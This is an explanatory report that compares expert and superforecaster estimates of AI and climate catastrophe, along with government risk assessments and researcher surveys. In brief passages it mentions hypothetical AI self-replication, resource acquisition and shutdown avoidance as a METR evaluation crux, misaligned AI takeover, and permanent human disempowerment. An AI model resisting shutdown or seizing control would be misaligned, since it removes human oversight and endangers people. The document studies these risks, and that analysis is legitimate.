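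Superforecasters and experts gave nearly the same forecasts for warming by 2100 relative to the late nineteenth century, at 2.6°C and 2.55°C respectively. Alexander takes this as a sign that both groups could use good data where it existed and diverged only over unprecedented events. That seems right, but agreement on the median temperature doesn't establish how many people would die at that temperature or how likely much more severe warming is.

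Subtracting the superforecasters' medians for the named hazards from their median for any cause is an unsound way to estimate climate risk, because medians of separate questions need not add up. Suppose three people give one hazard 3%, 0% and 0%, and another hazard 0%, 0% and 3%. Both medians are zero, but the median of the three totals is 3%. The pathogen estimates also came from the later survey, not from the tournament. For a catastrophe by 2100, the median for any cause was 9.05% and the medians for the named hazards add up to 7.98%, which leaves about 1.1% for everything else. The same subtraction for extinction leaves 0.53%, which is more than the superforecasters gave to AI.

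Superforecasters have estimated the risk of extinction from climate change outside the tournament. Good Judgment (2022), a forecasting company, asked them about emissions, deaths from severe weather, food, the Amazon, solar power and "the risk of extinction where climate change is a cause thereof". Ten subject experts reviewed the first forecasts and suggested further sources. But "a cause" is broad, and would include some deaths that the tournament's participants would have attributed to nuclear war. Comparing that estimate with the tournament's AI figures would mean comparing answers to different questions from different exercises. The tournament's AI figures can be compared with its own nuclear and pandemic figures, but it has no climate figure.

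### The 2025 accuracy check

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 short-range questions had answers, counting each part of a question separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) compares the forecasts with events. Experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%, and the superforecasters' median date for it was 2035. Across this question and three standard AI benchmarks, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and superforecasters 9.7%.

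Both groups were also too optimistic about climate technology, experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The median superforecaster had expected 320,000 tonnes and the median expert 600,000. These technologies are small parts of climate policy, so the forecasting errors barely change the outlook for warming.

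Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed in accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but the median still did not clearly beat the trend rule.

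The institute also found that the correlations between accuracy on short-run questions and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Superforecasters are usually trusted over experts because of their track records, but they showed no such advantage on these questions, so their records are not a good reason to dismiss the experts' 12%. The experts' better results on AI benchmarks do not show that the 12% is right either.

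Several things could explain the lack of a correlation. With only 38 questions, some of them closely related, luck has a large effect on anyone's score. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, so forecasters who expected little change scored well. Expecting little change doesn't help them judge the likelihood of a global catastrophe, because a catastrophe would be a break with the past. The benchmark questions also test a different belief from the one that divides the groups. Someone could accurately predict how well AI will do at mathematics and still not know whether a system far more capable than humans would turn against them.

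Waiting longer will not help much unless the worst happens. Suppose someone gives even odds to whether the experts' or the superforecasters' numbers for AI catastrophe are right. The experts put the chance of getting to 2030 without one at 99.65%, and the superforecasters put it at 99.99%. If 2030 arrives safely, the probability that the superforecasters are right becomes

0.9999 / (0.9999 + 0.9965) = 50.1%

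Even reaching 2100 safely would raise it only to about 53%. Estimates this low are almost impossible to refute by survival, so nobody can fairly claim to have been proved right so far.

The superforecasters' misses on AI count against their forecasts of how soon advanced AI might arrive. But their own answers suggest that correcting those forecasts would not bring their risk estimates close to the experts'. When they assumed general AI by 2070, their risk estimate rose only to 1%. The institute went back to some participants in May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and most did not want to change their forecasts. Newer surveys, such as the institute's 2026 panel of AI experts, may show whether later progress has changed experts' minds.

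### Anchoring and the spread within groups

People who have no clear idea of a probability tend to start from whatever number is in front of them, which psychologists call anchoring. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds such as "1 in 1,000", a difference of close to a factor of a million. The two versions also gave different examples of everyday probabilities, so either the format or the examples could have caused the difference.

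An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected a much smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because most experts already had views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A commenter replied that a smaller effect could still be large. Nobody has tested the effect on the participants, but if the format moved the experts' answers by even a thousandth as much as it moved the public's, their 3% estimate could have been well under 0.1%.

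The background material on AI risk also gave participants a list of earlier forecasts and expert surveys, one of which gave 5%. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the institute's research director, said that the experts' overall estimate of extinction risk was roughly in line with earlier work. As with the lists that preceded Ord's, this agreement is weak confirmation, because participants had seen earlier estimates. Karger also said that researchers do not know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events.

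The medians also don't show how much people within each group disagreed. The institute's statistical range for the superforecasters' median estimate of extinction from all causes was narrow, with an upper end only about twice the lower. That range shows how precisely the survey located the median, but not how far apart the superforecasters were or how unsure each of them felt. The institute's next project showed that a group can have a very stable median while its members' estimates differ by factors of a thousand.

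### The search for events that would change minds

In April and May 2023 the institute brought together 11 skeptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The skeptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The organizers recruited them largely through the funder, Open Philanthropy, and expected each of them to give a probability above 10%. Because the organizers chose people for their disagreement, the two groups' medians do not estimate what any profession believes.

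In the project described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024), a group of skeptics and a group of concerned participants debated for eight weeks whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The project defined this as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with a population below one million or a world economy of less than $1 trillion a year. Participants read background material, argued on a forum, and every two weeks met a member of the other group in a video call, where each tried to summarize the other's position. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

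By the end, the skeptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed the change to how governments and the public reacted to GPT-4, not to anything the skeptics had told them. Final estimates ranged from 0.0001% to 2% among the skeptics and from 2.4% to 55% among the concerned. The skeptics' mean was 0.46%, almost four times their median, because a few higher estimates pulled it up.

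Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so their disagreement does not seem to have come from misunderstanding. The participants therefore looked for cruxes, events they could observe by 2030 that would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the organizers proposed about 250. The organizers turned 33 of these into questions for ten-minute forecasts, and chose four for forecasts that took about an hour each.

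A good crux must be reasonably likely as well as important. Each forecaster estimates the probability of the near-term event, and the probability of the catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't. The average of the last two, weighted by the probability of each case, must equal the forecaster's current estimate for the catastrophe.

Rosenberg and colleagues use the example of a concerned participant who starts at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, this person's estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. A simple way to score the event is to weight each change by its probability:

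0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7 = 7.5 percentage points

In their matching example, a skeptic starts at 1%, also gives an event a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if it happens or 0.41% if it doesn't. By the same calculation, the expected shift is 0.2 × 2.37 + 0.8 × 0.59, or about 0.95 percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues used a more complex score, which compares each question with an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen. For at least half of the people in each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

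One of the strongest cruxes for the concerned group was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. According to Karger, such a finding would raise the skeptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But the skeptics gave it only about a 1% chance, so the question scored less than 0.02 percentage points for them on the simple score.

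Closing a disagreement is harder than moving one person's estimate. Suppose the concerned participant and the skeptic in the examples had been thinking of the same event. They start 24 points apart. If the event happens, they will be 2.8 points apart, and if it doesn't, 29.3. Weighted by the 20% chance that it happens and the 80% chance that it doesn't, the expected gap is still 24 points. This holds generally because a consistent forecaster's expected future estimate equals the present one. Two people who agree on how likely an event is therefore cannot expect that learning whether it happens will bring them closer on average. They can expect that only if they also disagree about the event's likelihood, because then the outcome will surprise one of them.

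The METR question would narrow the gap most. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that its answer would reduce the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. The groups also wanted different evidence. The concerned participants' best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the skeptics' were about lethal technologies and actual cases of AI systems seeking power. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI abilities were weak cruxes. This fits the 2025 accuracy check, in which both groups were wrong about AI benchmarks but the results gave little reason to prefer either view of the risk.

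The two groups were closer over longer periods. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned a 40% chance to a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being. If the skeptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance before 2100 would be less than 3%. Both groups also thought it likely that AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with medians of 90% for the skeptics and 88% for the concerned. But the skeptics expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in about 2450, and the concerned group in 2045.

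## Official and professional assessments that rank several hazards

The tournament produced figures for AI but none for climate change. The US government has commissioned an assessment that covers both hazards but deliberately does not use probabilities as the main way to compare them. Other official and professional bodies rank hazards by importance, and their rankings depend heavily on how far ahead they look.

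### The 2022 Act and its definitions

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. A research center that RAND, a policy research organization, runs for the department carried out the assessment. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the unclassified literature on AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. The Act refers to "emerging technologies" in general, which the team narrowed to AI and synthetic biology.

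Congress defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. A misaligned AI system that took permanent control but kept people alive would not count under this definition, but it would under Ord's. Global catastrophic risk covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", with no minimum number of deaths. A paper for the United Nations had proposed a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, but Willis and colleagues pointed out that cancer kills about 10 million people a year.

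They used that threshold alongside a broader test with four kinds of consequence: deaths, damage to ecosystems, breakdown of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. A disaster that killed few people could therefore qualify if it stopped society from functioning, and so could harms that build up slowly. But readers who accept everything in the assessment can still disagree about whether a given outcome is a global catastrophe.

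### Where the RAND team gives numbers

The summary of the assessment gives these likelihoods and trends:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Change over the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet about 3 km wide | Once in about 10 million years | Constant or decreasing |
| Supervolcanic eruption | Once in about 15,000 years | Constant |
| Climate change | This century, over 90% for warming above 2°C and under 1% for warming above 4°C | Increasing |
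| Nuclear war | Published estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No figure | Increasing |
| AI | No figure ("deeply uncertain") | Increasing, but with little confidence |

The most certain estimates are for the two natural hazards, which the team also expects to change least. The estimate for supervolcanoes is about 0.2% over the Act's 30 years.

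The climate figures come from the United Nations Environment Programme and assume current policies and countries' commitments under the Paris Agreement. They give the chance of each level of warming, which is P(s) in the formula for combining conditional estimates. They don't include P(C | s), the chance of a catastrophe at that level. Willis and colleagues consider 2°C catastrophic for some localities and regions but not for the world. They expect the risk of wider catastrophe to grow above 4°C but don't estimate by how much.

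The missing factor matters most at moderate temperatures. The same projections give a 73% chance of warming between 2°C and 3°C. If warming in that range had even a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe, it would contribute about 0.7 percentage points to the total risk. Even if warming above 4°C made catastrophe certain, it would contribute at most one percentage point.

For deaths, Willis and colleagues used a very high threshold from earlier research, a quarter of the world's population or about 2 billion people. They found no published study suggesting that climate change could kill that many in a single event. One projection they cite is 529,000 climate-related deaths a year by 2050. At that rate, 53 million people would die in a century, less than 3% of the threshold. But they also say that researchers understand very little about how climate damage spreads through food supply, migration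 and conflict, so the lack of a study is only modestly reassuring. Estimates of the yearly chance that several major grain regions fail together already range from 0.25% to 50%, depending on the crops and regions.

### Why there is no number for AI

Willis and colleagues give two main reasons for not focusing on probabilities. First, the evidence on several hazards is sparse, and they doubted that structured expert surveys could make up for this when a risk is new or poorly understood. Second, the six hazards arise from such different processes that comparing them mainly by probability "would submerge more information than it would reveal". They instead described the chain of events that could lead from each hazard to harm. For nuclear war, for example, an AI system might wrongly report an incoming attack and lead a human commander to retaliate. Governments can use a chain like this, unlike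 a single percentage, to see where they could intervene.

The first reason is less convincing, because sparse evidence justifies giving a wide range. The assessment's nuclear chapter includes a table of published estimates even though the team considers the true probability of nuclear war unknowable, but the AI chapter has no such table. Forecasts were available from the 2022 tournament, which Willis and colleagues cite for its definition of extinction.

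They assess the likelihood of an AI takeover in words, calling it unknowable over a century and seeing "no compelling evidence" that one could occur over the next 30 years. They warn elsewhere that low confidence in an estimate does not mean a low probability, so the 30-year finding does not imply a probability near zero. They also describe takeover scenarios as thought exercises without an empirical basis. This was a fair description of most of the literature in 2024, but it no longer holds after the July 2026 accident with OpenAI's agents.

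The chapters on climate change and AI also emphasize different periods. The warming probabilities extend to 2100, while the conclusion about AI takeover covers 30 years. Over roughly the same 30 years, the two conclusions are much closer, because Willis and colleagues also consider a global climate catastrophe unlikely by 2050.

Verbal judgments can conflict without anyone noticing. The AI chapter puts the chance that AI use causes a global environmental catastrophe at about the chance that humans cause one, "which seems high as it is". This is hard to reconcile with the climate chapter, which finds a low probability of global catastrophe in the next decade and no clear case that even 4–5°C of warming would be a global catastrophe. If both chapters had used percentages and stated the periods they covered, the team would have had to reconcile the estimates.

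### Acute and chronic risks in the United Kingdom

The UK Government assesses acute and chronic risks separately, using different methods. Its *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) covers acute risks, which are discrete events that need an emergency response, such as floods and terrorist attacks. Its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 chronic risks, which erode the economy, security or way of life over many years. They include climate change and AI.

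The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that officials score acute risks from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen gets a 4 for likelihood, which means a chance of 5–25%, and a 5 for impact, which means "catastrophic" for the UK rather than the world. Officials score a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. A global catastrophe would probably be one of those extremes, so the register contains little about it.

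Officials judge the likelihood of malicious acts over two years, because such threats change quickly, and of everything else over five. This alone can change a hazard's score. Suppose that sabotage of a water system and an accidental failure each have a constant hazard rate of 1.5% a year:

sabotage over two years: 1 − exp(−0.015 × 2) = 3.0%

accident over five years: 1 − exp(−0.015 × 5) = 7.2%

Sabotage would score 3 for likelihood (the band for 1–5%) and the accident would score 4, although both are equally likely in any given year.

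Chronic risks still affect the register because they make some emergencies worse, and the officials responsible for each acute risk have to take this into account. About 6.3 million properties in England are at risk of flooding, and climate change could raise that to 8 million by 2050. AI can make cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. Treating a risk as chronic suits climate change and a gradual loss of control to AI, but a sudden loss of control would be an emergency. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has a separate AI risk register that includes loss-of-control scenarios, according to an official answer in *Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament's record of parliamentary business.

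### How the period changes the order

The World Economic Forum, which hosts the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos, surveys experts about the severity of 33 risks. In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), more than 1,300 respondents produced these rankings:

| Risk | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
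| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

AI rose further between the two lists than any other risk. The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents considered AI's dangers relatively distant, or counted them under more immediate risks such as armed conflict and misinformation.

If two hazards have constant rates, the one with the higher rate is more likely over any period. The order can change with the length of the period when one rate is growing. Suppose that a weather disaster has a constant rate of 0.1% a year, while an AI disaster has a rate of zero for five years and 0.5% a year after that. Over two years, the weather disaster has a 0.2% chance and the AI disaster has none. Over ten years, the weather disaster has a 1% chance and the AI disaster has a 2.5% chance. The AI disaster becomes the more likely of the two once the period exceeds about six years, so a forecaster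 could rank the hazards differently over two years and over ten without changing any beliefs about them.

The Forum's long-term ranking looks only ten years ahead, but the most severe effects of climate change would come late this century. Its threshold is also far lower than a global catastrophe. According to Willis and colleagues, the Forum's 2023 report defined a global risk as one that would harm a significant proportion of the world's economic output, population or natural resources. News reports can overstate what the ranking shows. Down To Earth's *Extreme weather events world's most severe long-term risk for third year* (2026) called extreme weather "the single greatest long-term threat to humanity".

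Actuaries, who estimate risks for insurers and pension funds, found a similar shift toward AI. The Society of Actuaries Research Institute and Casualty Actuarial Society's *2026 Emerging Risk Survey Results* (2026) reports a survey of 350 risk managers in insurance and finance about 17 risks. Adverse outcomes of AI ranked first overall, according to *CAS and SOA Publish 2026 Emerging Risks Survey* (Li, 2026), but senior executives were more concerned about other risks in the short run. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Economic and Geopolitical Risks Top C-Suite Concerns in Emerging Risks Survey* reports that 25% chose unusual financial volatility as the risk that would have the greatest impact in 2026, 19% shifts in trade and globalization, and 14% extreme weather. For three or more years ahead, 27% chose AI as the greatest threat, according to Risk & Insurance's *AI and Geopolitical Shifts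 Top Emerging Risks for Insurance Industry in 2026* (2026).

These percentages are shares of votes, so an executive who chose AI might think a disaster has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. The executives were also thinking about their own organizations, and an AI failure could cost an insurer a lot of money without killing anyone. The survey is some evidence that people who manage risk for a living expect AI to matter more in a few years than it does now, but it isn't direct evidence about misalignment.

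### What a ranking offers a government

A ranking can be useful when advisers disagree about numbers. If one puts the chance of a severe pandemic at 20% and another at 2%, they can still agree that it deserves attention before a supervolcano. Unlike a probability alone, a ranking can also account for how bad an event would be by combining deaths, economic losses and damage to public services, as the British impact score does.

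Willis and colleagues place hazards on a chart by how widely the consequences would spread and how good the evidence is, which is arguably more useful than a single ranking. Storms made worse by climate change have regional effects and are supported by good evidence, so a government can make detailed emergency plans. Unaligned AI that matches or exceeds human abilities could have global effects, but the evidence is poor, so the team recommends research and new institutions.

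They also list what people could do at each stage of a disaster. For climate change, the options run from cutting emissions to expanding disaster recovery. For AI, they include safer design, human oversight and a pause in development until safety protocols exist, but there are none for recovery because it is too uncertain how a catastrophe would unfold. A government that accepted this would have to do most of its work on AI before any catastrophe began, whether it put the probability at 1% or 10%.

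Rankings don't show how much hazards differ in severity. The fifth-ranked hazard could be almost as severe as the first or a hundred times less severe. A hazard can also fall in the ranking only because others have risen. Extreme weather had been first or second in the World Economic Forum's two-year list for four years before dropping to fourth in 2026. The Forum reports that severity scores for most environmental risks also fell. The ranks alone would not reveal this, because growing concern about economic conflict between countries and about societal polarization, which both ranked above extreme weather that year, could have caused the same drop on its own.

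How a survey divides up hazards also affects its ranking. The top three entries in the World Economic Forum's ten-year list are extreme weather, biodiversity loss and critical change to Earth systems, and climate change contributes to all three. Misinformation and cyber insecurity, both of which AI can worsen, have their own entries. Merging or splitting entries could move climate change or AI up or down the list even if respondents' beliefs stayed the same.

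For global catastrophes, the most serious omission is the tail, the unlikely outcomes that would kill the most people. Suppose one hazard is certain to kill a million people, while another has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion. Ranking hazards by their most likely outcome puts the first on top, because the second will probably kill nobody. But the second hazard's expected death toll, its probability multiplied by the number of deaths, is 8 million. A government needs both the probability and the number of deaths to see that the second hazard is worse on average, and it cannot get either from the ranking.

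## Expert estimates of AI catastrophe in 2026

Since 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, has regularly asked the same group of people questions about AI. The group, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), includes AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In the ninth survey wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the institute asked how likely an AI-related global catastrophe is under different rates of AI progress.

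### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) applies the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The median expert gave these probabilities:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Neither scenario covers progress after 2030, so an expert could assume the slow scenario, still expect far more capable AI in 2050, and count its dangers in the estimate for 2100.

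The institute describes the risk under rapid progress as roughly five times higher, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is more than 12. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach 800 million deaths, because some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

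If progress is rapid, half of the 10% risk falls after 2050, two decades after AI catches up with the best humans. The median expert therefore seems to see a state risk, which continues for as long as people live with the technology, rather than a single test that humanity passes or fails when such AI arrives.

An overall probability requires the chance of each scenario, including a third scenario of moderate progress. The panel's answers to a 2025 question do not provide these chances, because the Forecasting Research Institute asked what percentage of panelists would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for 2030. A forecaster who is sure that 30% of panelists will choose rapid progress and 70% slow progress is sure that most will choose slow progress, and is therefore not giving rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute corrected how it had reported the answers after critics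 pointed out the error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel's forecasts of artificial general intelligence are a better guide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), this means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that it exists and, if so, a 25% chance that this happens by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20% by 2039. The rapid scenario requires physical skills as well and requires them nine years earlier, so the median expert presumably considers it much less likely than that. If rapid progress had a 10% chance and slow progress had the rest, the overall risk by 2100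 would be

0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 2% = 2.8%

The 2.8% figure is only an illustration, because medians from different questions don't combine exactly, and including some chance of moderate progress would probably raise it a little. But it is far below the 12% that the AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for the same event and date, and even the panel's figure for rapid progress is below 12%. AI advanced enormously between the two surveys, so the difference probably comes from who the experts were. Many of those in the tournament had ties to the effective altruism movement.

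Superforecasters and experts have converged in their views on the pace of AI. In 2022, superforecasters expected advanced AI later than experts did. On the 2026 panel, the superforecasters' median date for artificial general intelligence, if it arrives this century, was 2047, three years before the experts' median. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as experts did. The panel's ninth wave closed a month before the accident with OpenAI's agents, so its risk estimates don't reflect that event.

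### AI's share of the total, and smaller disasters

Under rapid progress, the median expert put the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15%. The institute also calculated AI's share of each expert's total, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If the 2% AI estimate under slow progress is 30% of the total, that total is about 7%. This leaves roughly five percentage points in both scenarios for all other hazards, including nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. However, this is another subtraction of medians, and it gives no separate figure for climate change.

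The shares also depend on how people attribute harm. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. By that reasoning, a famine that began with drought could count as AI-related if automated trading had emptied the grain markets. Others rejected the premise and treated the main non-AI hazards as substantial risks in their own right.

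The median expert gave a 62% chance that a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage, happens by the end of 2050. The superforecasters' median was 70% and the public's was 35%. If such an event happens, experts gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, which implies overall chances of about 31% and 16%. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. A global catastrophe would kill at least 16 million times as many people as this question's threshold of 50, so agreement that AI will cause serious accidents is weak evidence about the larger risk.

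### The warnings of autumn 2026

The estimates that alarmed the public in September 2026 came from individuals. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports his view that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks said that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years.

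Hubinger's estimate is much higher than the panel's, even without adjusting for their different time periods. If everyone died within ten years, more than 10% of people would have died by 2050, so Hubinger's probability of more than 10% for the first outcome implies at least that probability for the second. The panel's median expert gave the second outcome a 5% probability, and that estimate assumed rapid progress.

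Other researchers gave higher estimates, but for less clearly specified events. According to *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. That condition matters because the median expert on the LEAP panel gave an even chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. An overall estimate from Williams would have to include the cases in which governments act.

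The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that Neel Nanda of DeepMind gave at least a 10% chance of extinction and called that "ridiculously high". According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Paul Christiano expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and said that most people could then die. His warning is conditional, so someone could accept it and still expect developers to stop in time.

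These people know unreleased systems better than almost any outsider, and Marks said that the more senior employees are generally more concerned. That could be because they know more, or because people who were already worried about AI chose to work at a company that emphasizes its dangers. A few public statements are not enough to distinguish between these explanations, and researchers who consider the risk negligible have less reason to say so publicly.

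### Surveys of safety leaders and AI researchers

A larger group of worried specialists answered a survey in February 2026, before a small summit for leaders in the existential risk field. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

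The lowest answer was 5%, which is not surprising because the meeting was for people who had already decided to work on these risks. The question also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended civilization could count. "Permanent disempowerment" may include futures in which billions of people live well but machines make the decisions. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Another didn't count disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The 25% therefore cannot be used as an estimate of mass death from misaligned AI.

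In 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in general, covering 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. In one of several versions of the extinction question, the group asked for the chance that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean was much higher because a minority gave very high answers. The question specified no date and did not separate misalignment from misuse.

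About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the organizers worked hard to keep the sample from favoring people with particular views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined the invitation and objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others refused for the same reason, the 5% is too high for the whole profession, but nobody knows how many did.

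A later survey by University College London asked researchers an open-ended question about what one thing worried them most about AI. More than 4,000 took part, and Karanam concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that existential danger was not a leading concern. AI Impacts points out that only 4% of the people contacted responded. In any case, the two surveys' results are compatible, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about disinformation because it is already happening.

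Surveys of policy opinion are even harder to turn into probabilities. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A respondent could hold that view whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

Percentages of people are also easy to mistake for percentages of risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, covers a survey about AI and national security in which 33% of respondents expected AI to operate irrecoverably beyond human control within ten years. In the same survey, 40% gave at least a 5% chance that AI causes a catastrophe with 10 million deaths by 2050. The other 60% gave a lower chance or didn't answer, so the median among those who answered was probably below 5%. A catastrophe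 of that size would be about 80 times smaller than a global catastrophe.

### Misalignment as a separate risk

The study by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and their colleagues is unusual in rating misalignment separately from misuse. Saeri and colleagues collected answers in three rounds between September and November 2025, and showed the experts one another's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, the group that published the results, defined the levels for ten kinds of harm, including these two:

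| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

On average, experts gave misalignment a 9% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if governments and companies make pragmatic efforts to reduce AI risks, and about a 17% chance under business as usual. They considered AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks, which require a human to misuse the technology, slightly more likely to cause such harm, with a 12% chance if governments and companies make those efforts and a 21% chance if they don't.

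Most of the difference between MIT FutureTech's 9% by 2030 and the LEAP panel's 1% under rapid progress probably comes from their thresholds for catastrophe. MIT FutureTech told experts to rate an outcome by the highest level that any kind of harm reached, so a misaligned system that cost companies $100 billion and injured nobody would count as catastrophic, as would a worldwide collapse of democracy. The LEAP panel also answered a question about a smaller disaster that used the same $100 billion figure. Those answers imply a 16% chance by 2031, which is much closer to the MIT results.

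The MIT experts seem more worried than the panel, since their 17% covers one risk out of 24 and the panel's 16% covers any AI-driven disaster. Some of the MIT experts had nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks in their own specialties, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that experts worry most about those risks. The experts also disagreed most about the extremes, especially for risks like misalignment that have no historical record.

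None of the other surveys isolates misalignment. Like the 2022 tournament, the panel counts deaths caused by AI regardless of the AI's goals, and excludes a permanent loss of control that most people survive. Because this total includes mass death from misalignment, an expert who puts the total risk at 10% can consistently put that part at no more than 10%. Even the safety leaders had other dangers in mind. Of the 59, 43 wanted more effort to address the risk of people using AI to seize power, while the group on average slightly favored less effort on takeover by misaligned AI.

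### Why the answers differ so much

The choice of respondents can greatly affect an estimate of AI risk. The organizers of a public discussion of AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The median answer before the discussion was around 50%, compared with 5% among the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend and partly to AI's progress in the intervening two years. The Harvard version also added the word "unimpeded", which may have led people to imagine AI development without safeguards, and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in.

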